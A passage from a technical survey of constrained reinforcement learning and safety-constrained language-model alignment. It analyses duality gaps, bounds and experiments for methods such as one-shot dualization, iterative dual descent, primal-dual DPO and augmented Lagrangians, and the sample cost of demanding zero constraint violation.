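3. The multiplier is also off. Since D(λ_θ) ≤ D_θ(λ_θ) + Kν ≤ D_θ(λ⋆) + Kν ≤ D(λ⋆) + Kν, the dual error of λ_θ in the unrestricted problem is at most Kν. Strong convexity then puts λ_θ within √(2Kν/μ) of λ⋆.
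4. Moving the multiplier that far changes the slacks by at most ℓ√(2Kν/μ), which equals √(2ℓKν) × √(ℓ/μ).

Adding the shifts from steps 2 and 4 gives the bound. The ratio ℓ/μ is the condition number of the dual function D. When μ is small, D is nearly flat around its minimum, so a slight change in D can move the minimiser a long way. When ℓ is large, such a move changes the constraint values a lot.

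A bound on the violation alone does not need the condition number. The section on the square root showed that a policy with dual error ε and inner error η has a violation of at most (√ε + √η)√(2ℓ) for one constraint, without any strong convexity. Both errors are at most Kν here, so

violation ≤ 2√(2ℓKν)

Requiring the learned policy's slack to be close to the optimum's also rules out excessive caution. The condition number appears in the bound when we derive this closeness from the distance between the multipliers.

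The theory implies that a richer model makes the constrained problem easier to solve, as well as fitting the data better. Elenter and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records. They trained a small neural network to predict reoffending, with the constraint that its predictions stay nearly unchanged when the recorded gender or race changed. They reduced the network's capacity by first projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions. As capacity increased, the largest constraint violation among the late training iterates fell by up to a factor of ten. The last iterate was also close to a randomly drawn one in both accuracy and constraint satisfaction.

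Nobody can easily compute ν for a given network. Approximation theorems guarantee only that enough neurons make it as small as desired.

### Language models as one-step problems

A language model receives a prompt x and produces a response y. Treating the whole response as one action turns alignment into a one-step problem in which π(y | x) is the probability of the response. Developers usually train a reward model on human comparisons of responses, then train the language model to score well on it without moving too far from a reference model π_ref. The constrained version adds a safety score g:

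maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

subject to E[g(x, y)] − E_ref[g(x, y)] ≥ b

The first two expectations are over prompts and the trained model's responses, while E_ref uses the reference model's responses. The threshold b is therefore the required improvement over the reference model. We define h(x, y) = g(x, y) − E_ref[g] − b, so a policy's slack is E[h].

The KL penalty regularizes the policy as the entropy bonus does, with β in place of τ. If π_ref gave all responses equal probability, the two would differ only by a constant. But staying close to the reference model is part of the goal here, so researchers include the penalty when they measure the reward gap and do not count its effect as bias.

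Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use the fact that this problem has an explicit Lagrangian maximiser:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( (r(x, y) + λh(x, y)) / β ) / Z_λ(x)

Z_λ(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and it equals the average of the exponential over responses from the reference model. Substituting this formula into the Lagrangian gives, for every policy π,

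L(π, λ) = β E[ log Z_λ(x) ] − β E[ KL(π ‖ π_λ) ]

The last term is zero only at π = π_λ, so π_λ is the unique maximiser and

**D(λ) = β E[ log Z_λ(x) ]**

The second derivative of D is the average variance of h among responses to the same prompt, divided by β. In the condition number, the smoothness constant ℓ depends on the largest variance under any π_λ, and μ depends on the variance under the optimal policy. If nearly all of the optimal policy's responses to a given prompt are equally safe, D is flat near its minimum and λ⋆ is hard to determine precisely.

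### One training run at a precomputed multiplier

The formula for D contains only responses from the reference model, so an algorithm can minimise D before it trains anything. The one-shot method of Huang and colleagues has two stages:

1. Sample responses from the reference model, score them for reward and safety, and use the scores to find the λ that minimises the estimated D. The same scores serve for every choice of b and β.
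2. Train the language model once, for the combined reward r + λg.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses with a label for the better one. The method draws each label at random, and the response with the higher combined reward is more likely to be labelled better. With enough data and a model that can represent every policy, DPO leads to π_λ. A second version of the method replaces the reward and safety models with language models trained separately on human comparisons of helpfulness and of safety.

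The estimate of D becomes unreliable when β is small. With β = 0.1, raising a response's combined score by one point multiplies its weight in Z_λ by exp(10), or about 22,000. A few of the highest-scoring samples can then determine the estimate.

Huang and colleagues used Alpaca-7b-reproduced as the reference model, which has 7 billion parameters and gives both harmless and unsafe answers. They computed the multipliers from 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, for eight thresholds between −1.4 and 5.4. The trained models improved in safety by about as much as predicted and nearly met the constraints.

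### Repeated training with measured safety

The one-shot method does not check whether the trained model reaches the threshold. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds this check. Its algorithm, Constrained Alignment via Iterative Dualization (CAID), starts from the one-shot multiplier and runs dual descent. In each round, it generates responses with the current model to measure the slack, which is the improvement in the average safety score minus b. It then updates λ and trains the model for the combined reward r + λg.

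CAID minimises D_θ instead of D because the slack comes from the trained model. D_θ is convex even though the training problem is not, but D_θ can have corners, as in the two-action example.

Zhang and colleagues assume that for every policy π the model can represent a policy π_θ with two properties. For each prompt, the absolute differences between the two sets of response probabilities add up to at most ν, and the two KL penalties differ by at most ν. They then compare the trained policy with the unrestricted optimum π⋆ using two measures:

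R-OPT(π) = | regularised reward of π − regularised reward of π⋆ |

U-OPT(π) = the largest value of | slack of π − slack of π⋆ | over all constraints

Since π⋆ meets every constraint, the violation of π is at most U-OPT(π). U-OPT can be larger than the violation. In the two-action example, the always-safe policy has no violation but a U-OPT of 0.5. A bound on U-OPT is stricter than a bound on the violation because it also limits unnecessary caution. Similarly, R-OPT is stricter than the reward gap because it also counts reward above the optimum as an error.

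### The bounds for both methods

Let M be an upper limit on |r| and |h|. For one constraint, let

K = M + β + Mλ

where λ is the multiplier in question. With several constraints, the sum of the multipliers takes its place. The duality gap of the restricted problem is at most Kν, where K uses the optimal multiplier for a constraint that is tighter by Mν. This requires that some policy within the model's range also satisfies the tighter constraint with room to spare. The minimum of D_θ also differs from the unrestricted optimal value by at most a term of order ν.

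The error in the multiplier is of order √ν. If D is strongly convex around λ⋆ with constant μ, and λ_θ lies in that neighbourhood, then the argument in step 3 above gives

|λ_θ − λ⋆| ≤ √(2Kν/μ)

For the final policy, Zhang and colleagues also assume that strictly safe policies still exist after certain changes to the threshold. The table shows their bounds but omits small differences in which multiplier enters K.

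| Measure | One-shot policy, trained at λ⋆ | Iterative policy, trained at λ_θ |
|---|---|---|
| U-OPT | √(2ℓKν) | 2√((ℓ + ℓ²/μ)Kν) |
| R-OPT | λ⋆√(2ℓKν) + Kν | 2λ_θ√((ℓ + ℓ²/μ)Kν) + Kν |

The published theorem for the one-shot policy omits the factor λ⋆ from the bound on R-OPT, but the proof gives a bound that includes it. The reward bounds have the same structure as the identity in the section on the square root, where the reward gap equals the multiplier times the slack plus a smaller term.

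The iterative method has the larger bounds in this table because the one-shot multiplier is exact by assumption and λ_θ is not. So the bounds do not explain why repeated training should help, but the two-action example suggests a reason. The one-shot method trains at λ⋆ = 1 and gets the policy p = 0.45, which has a violation of 0.05. The iterative method measures this violation and raises λ until it passes 1.010, where the policy changes to p = 0.6. The measured slack of p = 0.6 then lowers λ again, so the user still has to choose a safe policy from those that training produced.

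The example also shows how loose the bounds can be. The forbidden interval gives ν = 0.15. At λ = 1, with M = 1 and τ = 0.1, K is 2.1 and the bound √(2ℓKν) is 1.25, although no policy in the example can be more than 0.5 from the threshold. The actual shortfall η in the Lagrangian is 0.0005, so √(2ℓη) is 0.05, which matches the true violation.

Nearly all of the looseness comes from replacing η with Kν. The Lagrangian is almost flat near its maximum, so a policy near the maximiser loses an amount proportional to the square of its distance from it. Taking the square root of that loss gives a quantity proportional to the distance itself, so the violation in the example shrinks in proportion to ν, not √ν, as the forbidden interval around 0.5 shrinks. A general proof of this kind would have to divide by the smallest probability that π_λ gives to any response, which is extremely small for a language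 model.

On real score scales, the guarantee requires a very small ν. Suppose β = 0.1, λ = 1, M = 30, and the standard deviation of the safety score among responses to one prompt is at most 5. Then ℓ is 250 and K is about 60. To guarantee that the one-shot policy's U-OPT is at most 1 point, ν must be at most 0.00003, on a scale where two completely different policies are 2 apart.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a small ν is reasonable because large networks can approximate very general functions and aligned models stay close to their reference model. But as stated, the assumption covers every policy, including one that gives an unrelated answer to each prompt, and a fixed network can hardly imitate all of these. The proofs apply the assumption only to Lagrangian maximisers, which are reweighted versions of the reference model, so a value of ν for those policies would be enough. The paper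 does not estimate this value for its models.

A further theorem covers noisy slack measurements and imperfect training. If the step size is a constant κ and the inner error is at most η in each round, the value of D_θ at the best multiplier found is within order κ + η of its minimum. This adds terms of order √κ and √η to the bounds on the reward gap and the constraint violation. The bounds apply to the model's exact Lagrangian maximiser at that multiplier, so they do not include the error of the final training run.

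### Results on helpfulness and safety

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of about 30,000 pairs of responses with human judgements of which is more helpful and which is safer. They started from the same 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model as Huang and colleagues and used the same reward and safety models for both training and evaluation. The iterative method trained for one pass over the data in each of four rounds, and the one-shot method trained for four passes at a fixed multiplier. Each update of λ used 64 responses to each of 600 prompts. The extra generating and scoring added about 150 minutes, bringing the total to roughly six hours per model.

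The table shows the average improvements over the reference model on the test prompts. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Threshold b | Safety, iterative | Safety, one-shot | Helpfulness, iterative | Helpfulness, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.47 [2.75, 4.19] | 0.35 [0.02, 0.68] | 9.27 | 7.33 |
| 4 | 3.47 [2.75, 4.19] | 1.88 [1.53, 2.22] | 9.27 | 7.48 |
| 5 | 5.76 [5.04, 6.48] | 2.29 [1.94, 2.63] | 9.77 | 7.25 |
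| 6 | 6.15 [5.45, 6.85] | 5.23 [4.87, 5.60] | 8.85 | 8.43 |
| 7 | 7.14 [6.44, 7.84] | 6.50 [6.10, 6.89] | 8.63 | 6.93 |
| 8 | 8.73 [8.06, 9.40] | 9.29 [8.87, 9.70] | 7.04 | 4.39 |
| 9 | 11.42 [10.97, 11.87] | 9.57 [9.16, 9.98] | 6.88 | 4.27 |

The iterative method's average result reached the threshold in six of the seven cases, and the one-shot method's did in two. The evidence for the iterative method is weaker after accounting for sampling error, because its whole confidence interval lies above the threshold only for b = 5, 8 and 9. Its results for b = 3 and b = 4 are identical, including the confidence intervals, so they may not come from two separate models.

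If the constraint binds at the optimum, the optimal safety improvement is exactly b, and the distance between the measured improvement and b estimates U-OPT. This distance averages 0.74 points for the iterative method and 1.52 for the one-shot method. The iterative method's largest error is at b = 9, where the model exceeds the threshold by 2.4 points. Exceeding the threshold doesn't violate the constraint, so a user who checks only the constraint would miss this error.

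The iterative method was also more helpful at every threshold. But its model for b = 5 scored higher on both measures than its models for b = 3 and b = 4. The network could therefore represent a better policy for those two thresholds, at least before counting the KL penalty, so its limited range of policies cannot fully explain the error.

The one-shot results differ from those of Huang and colleagues, whose trained models closely followed the predicted safety improvements. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the one-shot model for b = 3 fell short by more than 2.6 points. The theory assumes that training reaches the maximum of the Lagrangian among the policies the model can represent, and a fixed multiplier cannot correct for a run that fails to reach it.

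Zhang and colleagues also trained one model with DPO for helpfulness alone and one for safety alone, as reference points for the trade-off. To check the results with a different judge, they had the language model gpt-4o-mini compare the iterative and one-shot models' answers. It tended to rate the iterative models higher on both helpfulness and safety at most thresholds. On 100 harmful requests from a standard set of attacks, it rated the iterative models safer at every threshold.

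In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA2-7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of human preferences. They then trained it to be more helpful under two constraints, a threshold for harmlessness and one for humour. They tested 14 pairs of thresholds on 2,000 prompts but did not include a one-shot comparison. The next table shows five of the pairs.

| Thresholds (harmlessness, humour) | Harmlessness gain | Humour gain | Helpfulness gain |
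|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| 0.3, 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.95, 0.55 | 1.03 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| 1.0, 1.0 | 1.08 | 1.21 | −0.02 |

Stricter thresholds generally reduced the gain in helpfulness, and the last model had no gain left. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models generally satisfy the constraints. On average scores, 7 of the 14 models met both thresholds, five missed by less than 0.08, and the two in the first two rows of the table missed by a large margin. The thresholds in those two rows were achievable, because the model in the last row satisfies both pairs. The two models missed them because three rounds of training had not brought the multipliers and the policy close enough to the solution.

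### A preset multiplier and training in two stages

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, avoid training for a combined reward. The exponential in the formula for π_λ splits into a factor for reward and a factor for safety, so the optimal policy satisfies

π⋆(y | x) ∝ π_r(y | x) exp( λ⋆ g(x, y) / β )

Here π_r is the policy optimal for reward alone. A developer can therefore align a model for reward first and then realign it for safety, using π_r as the new reference model and β/λ⋆ as the weight of the KL penalty. In theory the order does not matter. Each stage can use its own dataset and training algorithm, and the developer can start from a model that someone else has already aligned for helpfulness.

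The method does not compute λ⋆. The user sets a multiplier λ̂, and the bounds on both gaps contain the exponential of

(2/β) × ( uncertainty in the reward and safety scores + B|λ⋆ − λ̂| )

where B limits the size of the scores. With β = 0.1 and B = 1, an error of 0.1 in the multiplier contributes a factor of exp(2), or about 7, and an error of 0.3 a factor of about 400. Since the user does not know λ⋆, the bound cannot certify a particular model. The bound on the violation also requires the trained policy to pass the constraint according to the estimated safety scores.

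The exponential overstates how sensitive the problem is to a wrong multiplier. If the scores are exact and the model can represent every policy, the slack of π_λ changes by at most ℓ|λ⋆ − λ̂|, which is linear in the multiplier's error, as in the section on the square root. The exponential appears because the proof handles errors in scores learned from preference data by bounding the ratio between the probabilities of the trained and the optimal policy.

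In practice, Wachi and colleagues either try several values of β/λ or interpolate between two models. To interpolate, they train one model for reward only, realign a copy of it with a deliberately large λ, and average the weights of the two networks in different proportions. Averaging requires no further training, but it does not in general produce π_λ for an intermediate multiplier.

Wachi and colleagues tested the method on the same Alpaca model and dataset family. GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. Models aligned with DPO first for helpfulness and then for safety beat Safe RLHF on both measures. Safe RLHF is an earlier method that updates the language model and the multiplier together. The order of the stages usually made little difference, but it noticeably changed the results at β/λ = 0.01. Wachi and colleagues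 suggest that the limits of the model or an optimisation error in DPO could be responsible. The comparison used win rates against the starting model, so it does not show how closely the method meets a chosen threshold.

### Closing the duality gap with a quadratic penalty

All of these methods accept the duality gap and bound its effects. An augmented Lagrangian can remove it. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, add a quadratic penalty with weight w > 0 to the usual price on the constraint. For one constraint and u = b − V_c(π), their function becomes, in the notation used here,

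L_w(π, λ) = V_r(π) − ( max(0, λ + 2wu)² − λ² ) / (4w)

When λ + 2wu is positive, the subtracted term is λu + wu², the ordinary Lagrangian term plus the penalty. In the picture of achievable points, a curve replaces the straight touching line. If it bends enough, the curve can reach into a dent in the region that a straight line would pass over.

In the two-action example with the forbidden interval and no entropy bonus, the function at λ = 0 is the reward minus w times the squared violation. The policy p = 0.45 scores 0.55 − 0.0025w, and p = 0.6 scores 0.4. For any w above 60, p = 0.6 is the only maximiser, and the dual value of 0.4 equals the best safe reward within the model's range, so the gap of 0.1 disappears.

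Boero and colleagues prove strong duality in this sense without assuming anything about ν. They mainly assume that the losses are continuous and bounded, that the set of allowed weights is closed, and that the nearly feasible weights with a nearly optimal objective form a compact set. A finite optimal pair of λ and w requires further conditions, including smooth losses and conditions on their first and second derivatives at the optimum. Under a suitable rule for λ and w, every late iterate nearly satisfies the constraints, and if the multipliers are bounded, its objective is also close to the best. The user therefore doesn't need to average iterates or draw one at random.

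The result compares the trained model with the best model in its own class, so it does not remove the reward lost because the class is limited. In the example, that loss is still 0.1, the difference between p = 0.5 and p = 0.6. The theorem also requires training to get ever closer to the global optimum over the network's weights, which nobody can guarantee for a large network.

The penalty squares an expected total, so maximising L_w is not an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a fixed reward. But at any policy, the gradient of L_w equals the gradient for the combined reward r + λ′c, where λ′ = max(0, λ + 2wu). Each policy-gradient step can therefore use standard methods, with a multiplier that adjusts immediately to the current violation.

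Boero and colleagues tested the augmented Lagrangian method only on fairness in the COMPAS classification task. The multipliers oscillated much less than with the ordinary Lagrangian under the same settings. Changing the recorded gender altered 1.5% of the last model's predictions, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary method's last model, and accuracy was slightly higher. A model drawn at random from those the ordinary method produced did about as well as the augmented method's last model.

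## Finite data, and the price of demanding zero violation

So far, a policy's reward and safety totals have mostly been treated as exact. In practice, an algorithm estimates them from a finite number of runs, labels or human comparisons. An error in the safety estimate adds proportionally to the constraint violation, and also adds to the reward gap after being multiplied by λ. A developer who accepts no violation can train against a stricter threshold, but this lowers the reward and requires much more data.

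### Learning from two sets of comparisons

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, analyse a language model whose developer knows neither the reward nor the safety score. The model should maximise expected reward minus the KL penalty, while its expected cost stays at or below zero. The cost c is a safety score with its sign reversed, so the slack is minus the expected cost. Human annotators provide three kinds of data:

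- pairs of responses with a label for the more helpful one
- pairs with a label for the more harmful one
- single responses with a label of safe or unsafe.

The analysis assumes that annotators' noisy labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), an annotator picks y₁ as more harmful than y₂ with probability σ(c(y₁) − c(y₂)), and calls a single response unsafe with probability σ(c(y)). The helpfulness labels follow the same formula with r in place of c.

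The algorithm first trains a helpful model π_r with DPO, using only the helpfulness comparisons. It then runs K rounds of three steps:

1. Train a model π_k for the current multiplier on the harm comparisons.
2. Sample N responses from π_k, collect M safe-or-unsafe labels for each, and estimate the expected cost.
3. Raise λ if the estimate is positive and lower it if the estimate is negative, keeping λ between 0 and 2ρ.

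Here ρ is a known upper bound on the optimal multiplier λ⋆, not the starting distribution as in earlier sections. The bound comes from the Slater condition, which requires a strictly safe policy. A model that refuses harmful questions could serve as that policy.

The first step needs a trick, because no annotator has compared responses by the combined score r − λc. The formula for the Lagrangian maximiser π_λ gives r − λc as β log(π_λ/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The helpful model gives r in the same way. Subtracting one from the other removes both r and π_ref:

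c(y₁) − c(y₂) = (β/λ) [ log( π_r(y₁)/π_λ(y₁) ) − log( π_r(y₂)/π_λ(y₂) ) ]

The algorithm substitutes this into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the model until it fits the harm comparisons. Du and colleagues prove that this gives the same solutions as fitting a separate cost model and then maximising the Lagrangian. The method trains two models instead of three, which saves memory. The permitted interval for λ includes 0, where the formula fails, so their implementation updates log λ to keep λ positive.

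### The error bound, term by term

Theorem 4.2 bounds both gaps with high probability. Let c_max be the largest possible size of the cost and λ₁ the initial multiplier. Up to constant factors,

reward gap ≤ λ₁ c_max/√K + B

violation ≤ (c_max/(ρ√K)) × ( (λ₁ − 2ρ)²/λ₁ + λ₁ ) + B/ρ

B collects all the errors from finite data. The table lists its parts for λ₁ = ρ, without constants and logarithmic factors. W, G_c and G_r are explained below.

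| Source of error | Effect on reward gap | Effect on violation |
|---|---|---|
| Finite number of rounds K | ρ c_max/√K | c_max/√K |
| N sampled responses per round | ρ c_max/√N | c_max/√N |
| M labels per response | ρ W/√M | W/√M |
| Harm comparisons | ρ G_c | G_c |
| Helpfulness comparisons | G_r | G_r/ρ |

The first row is the usual 1/√K error of averaged primal-dual methods, but here each round trains a language model.

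The next two rows come from estimating the cost of the current model. A small sample of responses may not be typical of the model, and the cost of each response is uncertain when it has few labels. The algorithm estimates a response's cost by applying the inverse of σ to its share of "unsafe" labels, and this inverse is very steep near 0 and 1. For large M, the factor W is about exp(c_max) + exp(−c_max) + 2, which is about 150 for c_max = 5. A response with cost −5 gets an "unsafe" label only 0.7% of the time, so a few labels give little information about how safe it is. If all of them are "safe", the estimated cost is minus infinity. For c_max = 5, the bound is meaningful only if M exceeds about 22,000 times a logarithmic factor.

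The last two rows depend on how well the comparisons cover the relevant responses. G_c and G_r average the uncertainty about each response, first over the responses of the optimal policy and then over those of the policies π_k. The data must therefore cover the responses the algorithm produces during training as well as those of a good policy. Both terms also contain the square root of the number of possible prompt-response pairs, because the analysis treats every pair as a separate table entry and doesn't use feedback on one response to learn about similar ones. The bound is useful for showing how the errors combine, but it gives no usable number for a real language model, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10^2000 possible responses of 512 tokens.

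The coverage terms, as stated, do not quite support Du and colleagues' claim that both gaps can come arbitrarily close to zero with enough data and sufficient coverage. Suppose a single prompt has two possible responses, and annotators compare them n times. The comparisons determine the difference between the two costs with an error of order 1/√n, but not their common level. G_c measures the uncertainty about each response separately, so it stays above c_max/√2 however large n is. The proof can avoid this problem because the errors enter it only as differences between two policies on the same prompts, so the common level cancels. Measuring coverage for these differences would restore the 1/√n rate. The safe-or-unsafe labels provide the common level needed for the constraint.

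A second version of the algorithm collects new comparisons during training. It gives a bonus to responses that the existing data cover poorly, and its bounds no longer depend on the coverage of the initial data. However, it needs many more comparisons. It collects on the order of K² new pairs in each of K rounds, and K must be of order 1/α² to reach a target accuracy α, so the total is of order 1/α⁶.

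### Why the violation bound contains a division by ρ

The linear split for averaged policies divides the total error by ρ because the upper end of the interval for λ is 2ρ, which is at least twice λ⋆.

A large ρ does not by itself make the policy safe, because it shrinks the effect of reward errors on the violation but not the effect of cost errors. During training, λ can rise to 2ρ and multiply any error in the cost, so the cost errors in B carry a factor of ρ that cancels when B is divided by ρ. The reward errors have no such factor.

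Suppose the cost errors add up to 0.1 and the reward errors to 0.5, ignoring constants and the error from finite K. With ρ = 2, the bound on the reward gap is 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7, and the bound on the violation is 0.1 + 0.5/2 = 0.35. With ρ = 10, the reward bound rises to 1.5 and the violation bound falls to 0.15. No choice of ρ brings the violation bound below the total cost error of 0.1, so getting below that requires better cost data.

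The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all K rounds, not to any single model. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent every policy, and Du and colleagues leave limited models to future work. The bounds of Zhang and colleagues in the previous section cover the model's limits but not the errors from learning reward and cost, so neither analysis covers both.

### Experiments with primal-dual DPO

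Du and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF to train the same 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model as the studies in the previous section. They tested one version of their method with λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4 and another that adapts λ. The adaptive version starts from the model trained at λ = 2, measures cost with an existing cost model instead of human labels, and runs for 20 steps, which take less than an hour. Neither version returns a policy drawn at random from many rounds, so the experiments test the training objective more than the theorem.

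On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, both versions beat all the other methods. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, both did worse than Beaver-v3, a published model trained with Safe RLHF, which keeps separate reward and cost models. Beaver-v3 needed eight 80-gigabyte processors, while the fixed-λ version ran on one with 96 gigabytes. For λ of 2 or more, the fixed version did about as well as the interpolated models of Wachi and colleagues, and the adaptive version did better than those models.

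The scores came from the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models, which could favour Beaver-v3. But GPT-4 also ranked Beaver-v3 first on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. It tended to give safer models higher helpfulness scores, so its ratings show no clear trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

The next table shows how the adaptive version responded to the cost threshold on the same test prompts.

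| Cost threshold | Measured cost | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

A looser threshold gave a more helpful and less safe model, as expected. However, the measured cost is above the threshold in three of the four rows. Training and testing used different cost models, whose scales may differ, so the table cannot show whether the constraint was satisfied. Raising the threshold from just 1.495 to 1.5 increased helpfulness by 5.7 points, which suggests that the outcome of such a short run is unstable.

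The table is also hard to reconcile with the main comparison, which used a threshold of 1.495. With the same scoring models and test set, the fixed version with λ = 3 had a cost of −10.60 and a helpfulness of 0.14. Both scores are better than those of the adaptive version in the second row, yet the adaptive version did better in the main comparison.

A further test cut the helpfulness data from about 27,000 comparisons to about 270, with λ fixed at 3. Helpfulness fell from 0.14 to −0.69, while safety improved by 1.5 points. The reward errors made the model more cautious here, although under the theorem such errors can increase the violation.

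### Training against a stricter threshold

All the bounds so far allow a small violation. The standard fix is to train with the stricter threshold b + κ instead of b. From here on, κ is this tightening, not a step size. If training misses this threshold by at most κ, the policy's safety total is at least b + κ − κ = b. So κ must be at least as large as the bound on the violation, including any error in the estimated safety total.

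The stricter threshold excludes some policies that are safe, so it costs reward. Let v(u) again be the best reward at threshold b + u, and let λ_κ be an optimal multiplier for the tightened problem. The price inequality from the first section says that loosening a threshold by κ gains at most κ times the multiplier. Starting from b + κ and loosening back to b gives

v(0) − v(κ) ≤ κ λ_κ

The same inequality, applied at b, shows that the loss in reward is at least κλ⋆. The upper bound contains the multiplier of the tightened problem because each further increase in the threshold can reduce the optimal reward by more.

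Mixing two policies gives a limit that one can compute in advance. Let π_s be a policy with slack ζ. Follow π_s with probability κ/ζ and the best safe policy π⋆ otherwise. The mixture has a slack of at least κ, so it meets the stricter threshold, and it loses at most a share κ/ζ of the difference in reward between the two policies. Without an entropy bonus, this means

v(0) − v(κ) ≤ κ / ((1 − γ) ζ)

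In the two-action example with τ = 0.1, suppose the violation bound √(2ℓε) is 0.025. The training threshold must then be 0.525. The best policy under this threshold takes the safe action 52.5% of the time, and its regularised reward is 0.5442 instead of 0.5693, a loss of 0.0251. The loss lies between κλ⋆ = 0.0250 and κλ_κ = 0.0253.

The optimisation error can also make the policy too cautious. With the same dual error in the tightened problem, the probability of the safe action can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.55. At 0.55, the total loss of regularised reward is about 0.05, half from the tightening and half from the overshoot. In this example, a user who requires zero violation can lose up to about 2κ times the multiplier.

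Another one-step example shows how much reward a policy can lose when it must be slightly safer. A standard action earns reward 1 and has safety 0.5, exactly the threshold. A backup action earns reward 0 and has safety 0.55. The best safe policy always takes the standard action. If the threshold rises by κ = 0.01, the policy has to take the backup action 20% of the time and loses 0.2 of reward. This loss equals κλ_κ, where λ_κ = 1/0.05 = 20. In the original problem λ = 0 is already an optimal multiplier, so we can't use that multiplier to predict the loss.

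### How many more samples zero violation takes

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, determined how much data it takes to meet each requirement when a simulator can return a random next state for any state and action. The algorithm draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities, runs a primal-dual method in the estimated model, and returns an averaged policy.

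They distinguish two goals. Relaxed feasibility allows a reward gap and a violation of up to α each. Strict feasibility allows the same reward gap but no violation. Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, and ζ the largest slack that any policy achieves. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total numbers of samples are

relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ α²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ζ² α²)

The relaxed case needs the same amount of data as a problem with no constraint, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the strict case that matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors. Demanding zero violation therefore multiplies the data needed by 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²), the square of the ratio of the safety total's range to the Slater margin.

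With γ = 0.9, totals range from 0 to 10. For α = 0.1, the relaxed formula gives 100,000 samples per state and action, ignoring constants. Strict feasibility takes four times as many if the margin is 5, and 400 times as many, or 40 million, if the margin is 0.5.

The relaxed algorithm lowers the threshold by 3α/8, so the best safe policy still meets the lowered threshold in the estimated model even if its estimated safety total is 3α/8 too low. The returned policy violates the original threshold by at most α, made up of 3α/8 from the lower threshold, 3α/8 from estimation and α/4 from optimisation. Lowering the threshold also creates slack that keeps the multiplier bounded even if the true margin ζ is tiny, which is why ζ does not appear in the relaxed formula.

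The strict algorithm raises the threshold by κ, and estimation and optimisation errors together may use up at most κ. The best safe policy may look κ less safe than it is, so in the estimated model it can fall short of the stricter threshold by 2κ. The resulting loss of reward is up to 2κ times the multiplier, which can be of order 1/((1 − γ)ζ). To keep the loss below α, the proof sets

κ = α(1 − γ)ζ / 40

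For γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and ζ = 0.5, κ is 0.000125. The algorithm must therefore estimate the safety total, which ranges from 0 to 10, to within about 0.0001. The number of samples required grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, which produces the extra factor.

The backup-action example shows why a better algorithm cannot avoid this. Suppose the true safety value of the standard action is 0.5, but an agent can measure it only to within 0.01. Its measurements are then also consistent with a value of 0.49, which would require the backup action one time in six. An agent that must never violate the constraint has to use the backup action that often, and it loses 0.17 of reward unnecessarily. To keep the loss near 0.01, the agent must measure safety to within about 0.0005, which is 20 times as precise and takes about 400 times as many samples. This is in line with 1/ζ² for a margin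 of 0.05.

These are worst-case results. In the original two-action example, λ⋆ is 1 at every threshold below 1, so a small margin does not by itself mean that tightening the constraint loses much reward. The zero-violation guarantee holds with high probability over the samples and covers only the expected safety total of the averaged policy.

The same separation appears without discounting. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies the average reward per step over an endless run. Two numbers replace the discount factor. H measures how much a policy's accumulated reward depends on where it starts, and B limits the expected time before the process settles into states that it keeps revisiting. The relaxed problem takes on the order of SA(B + H)/α² samples, and the strict one takes 1/ζ² times as many, again with a matching lower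 bound. Average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so 1/ζ² is again the squared ratio of range to margin. The published proof sketch sets κ with an extra factor of 1 − γ carried over from the discounted case, and that κ would require more samples than the stated bound. A κ of order αζ fits the bound, since the multiplier is then at most of order 1/ζ.

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) proves upper bounds on the number of samples needed with d constraints. The bounds grow in proportion to d for relaxed feasibility and d³ for strict feasibility. A factor of d arises because the proof covers a grid of possible multipliers whose size grows exponentially with d. The paper proves no lower bounds, so the number of samples actually needed may grow more slowly.

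### Zero violation without an estimated model, and from old data

Tightening also works for methods that never estimate the transition probabilities. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) uses it in a randomised primal-dual method that updates visitation frequencies directly from simulator samples. The method reaches zero violation with on the order of 1/α² samples. The best earlier result of this kind was 1/α⁵, for the Triple-Q algorithm, though that algorithm does not need a simulator. Bai and colleagues' method also handles goals that are concave functions of the visitation frequencies, such as fairness between several users of a resource.

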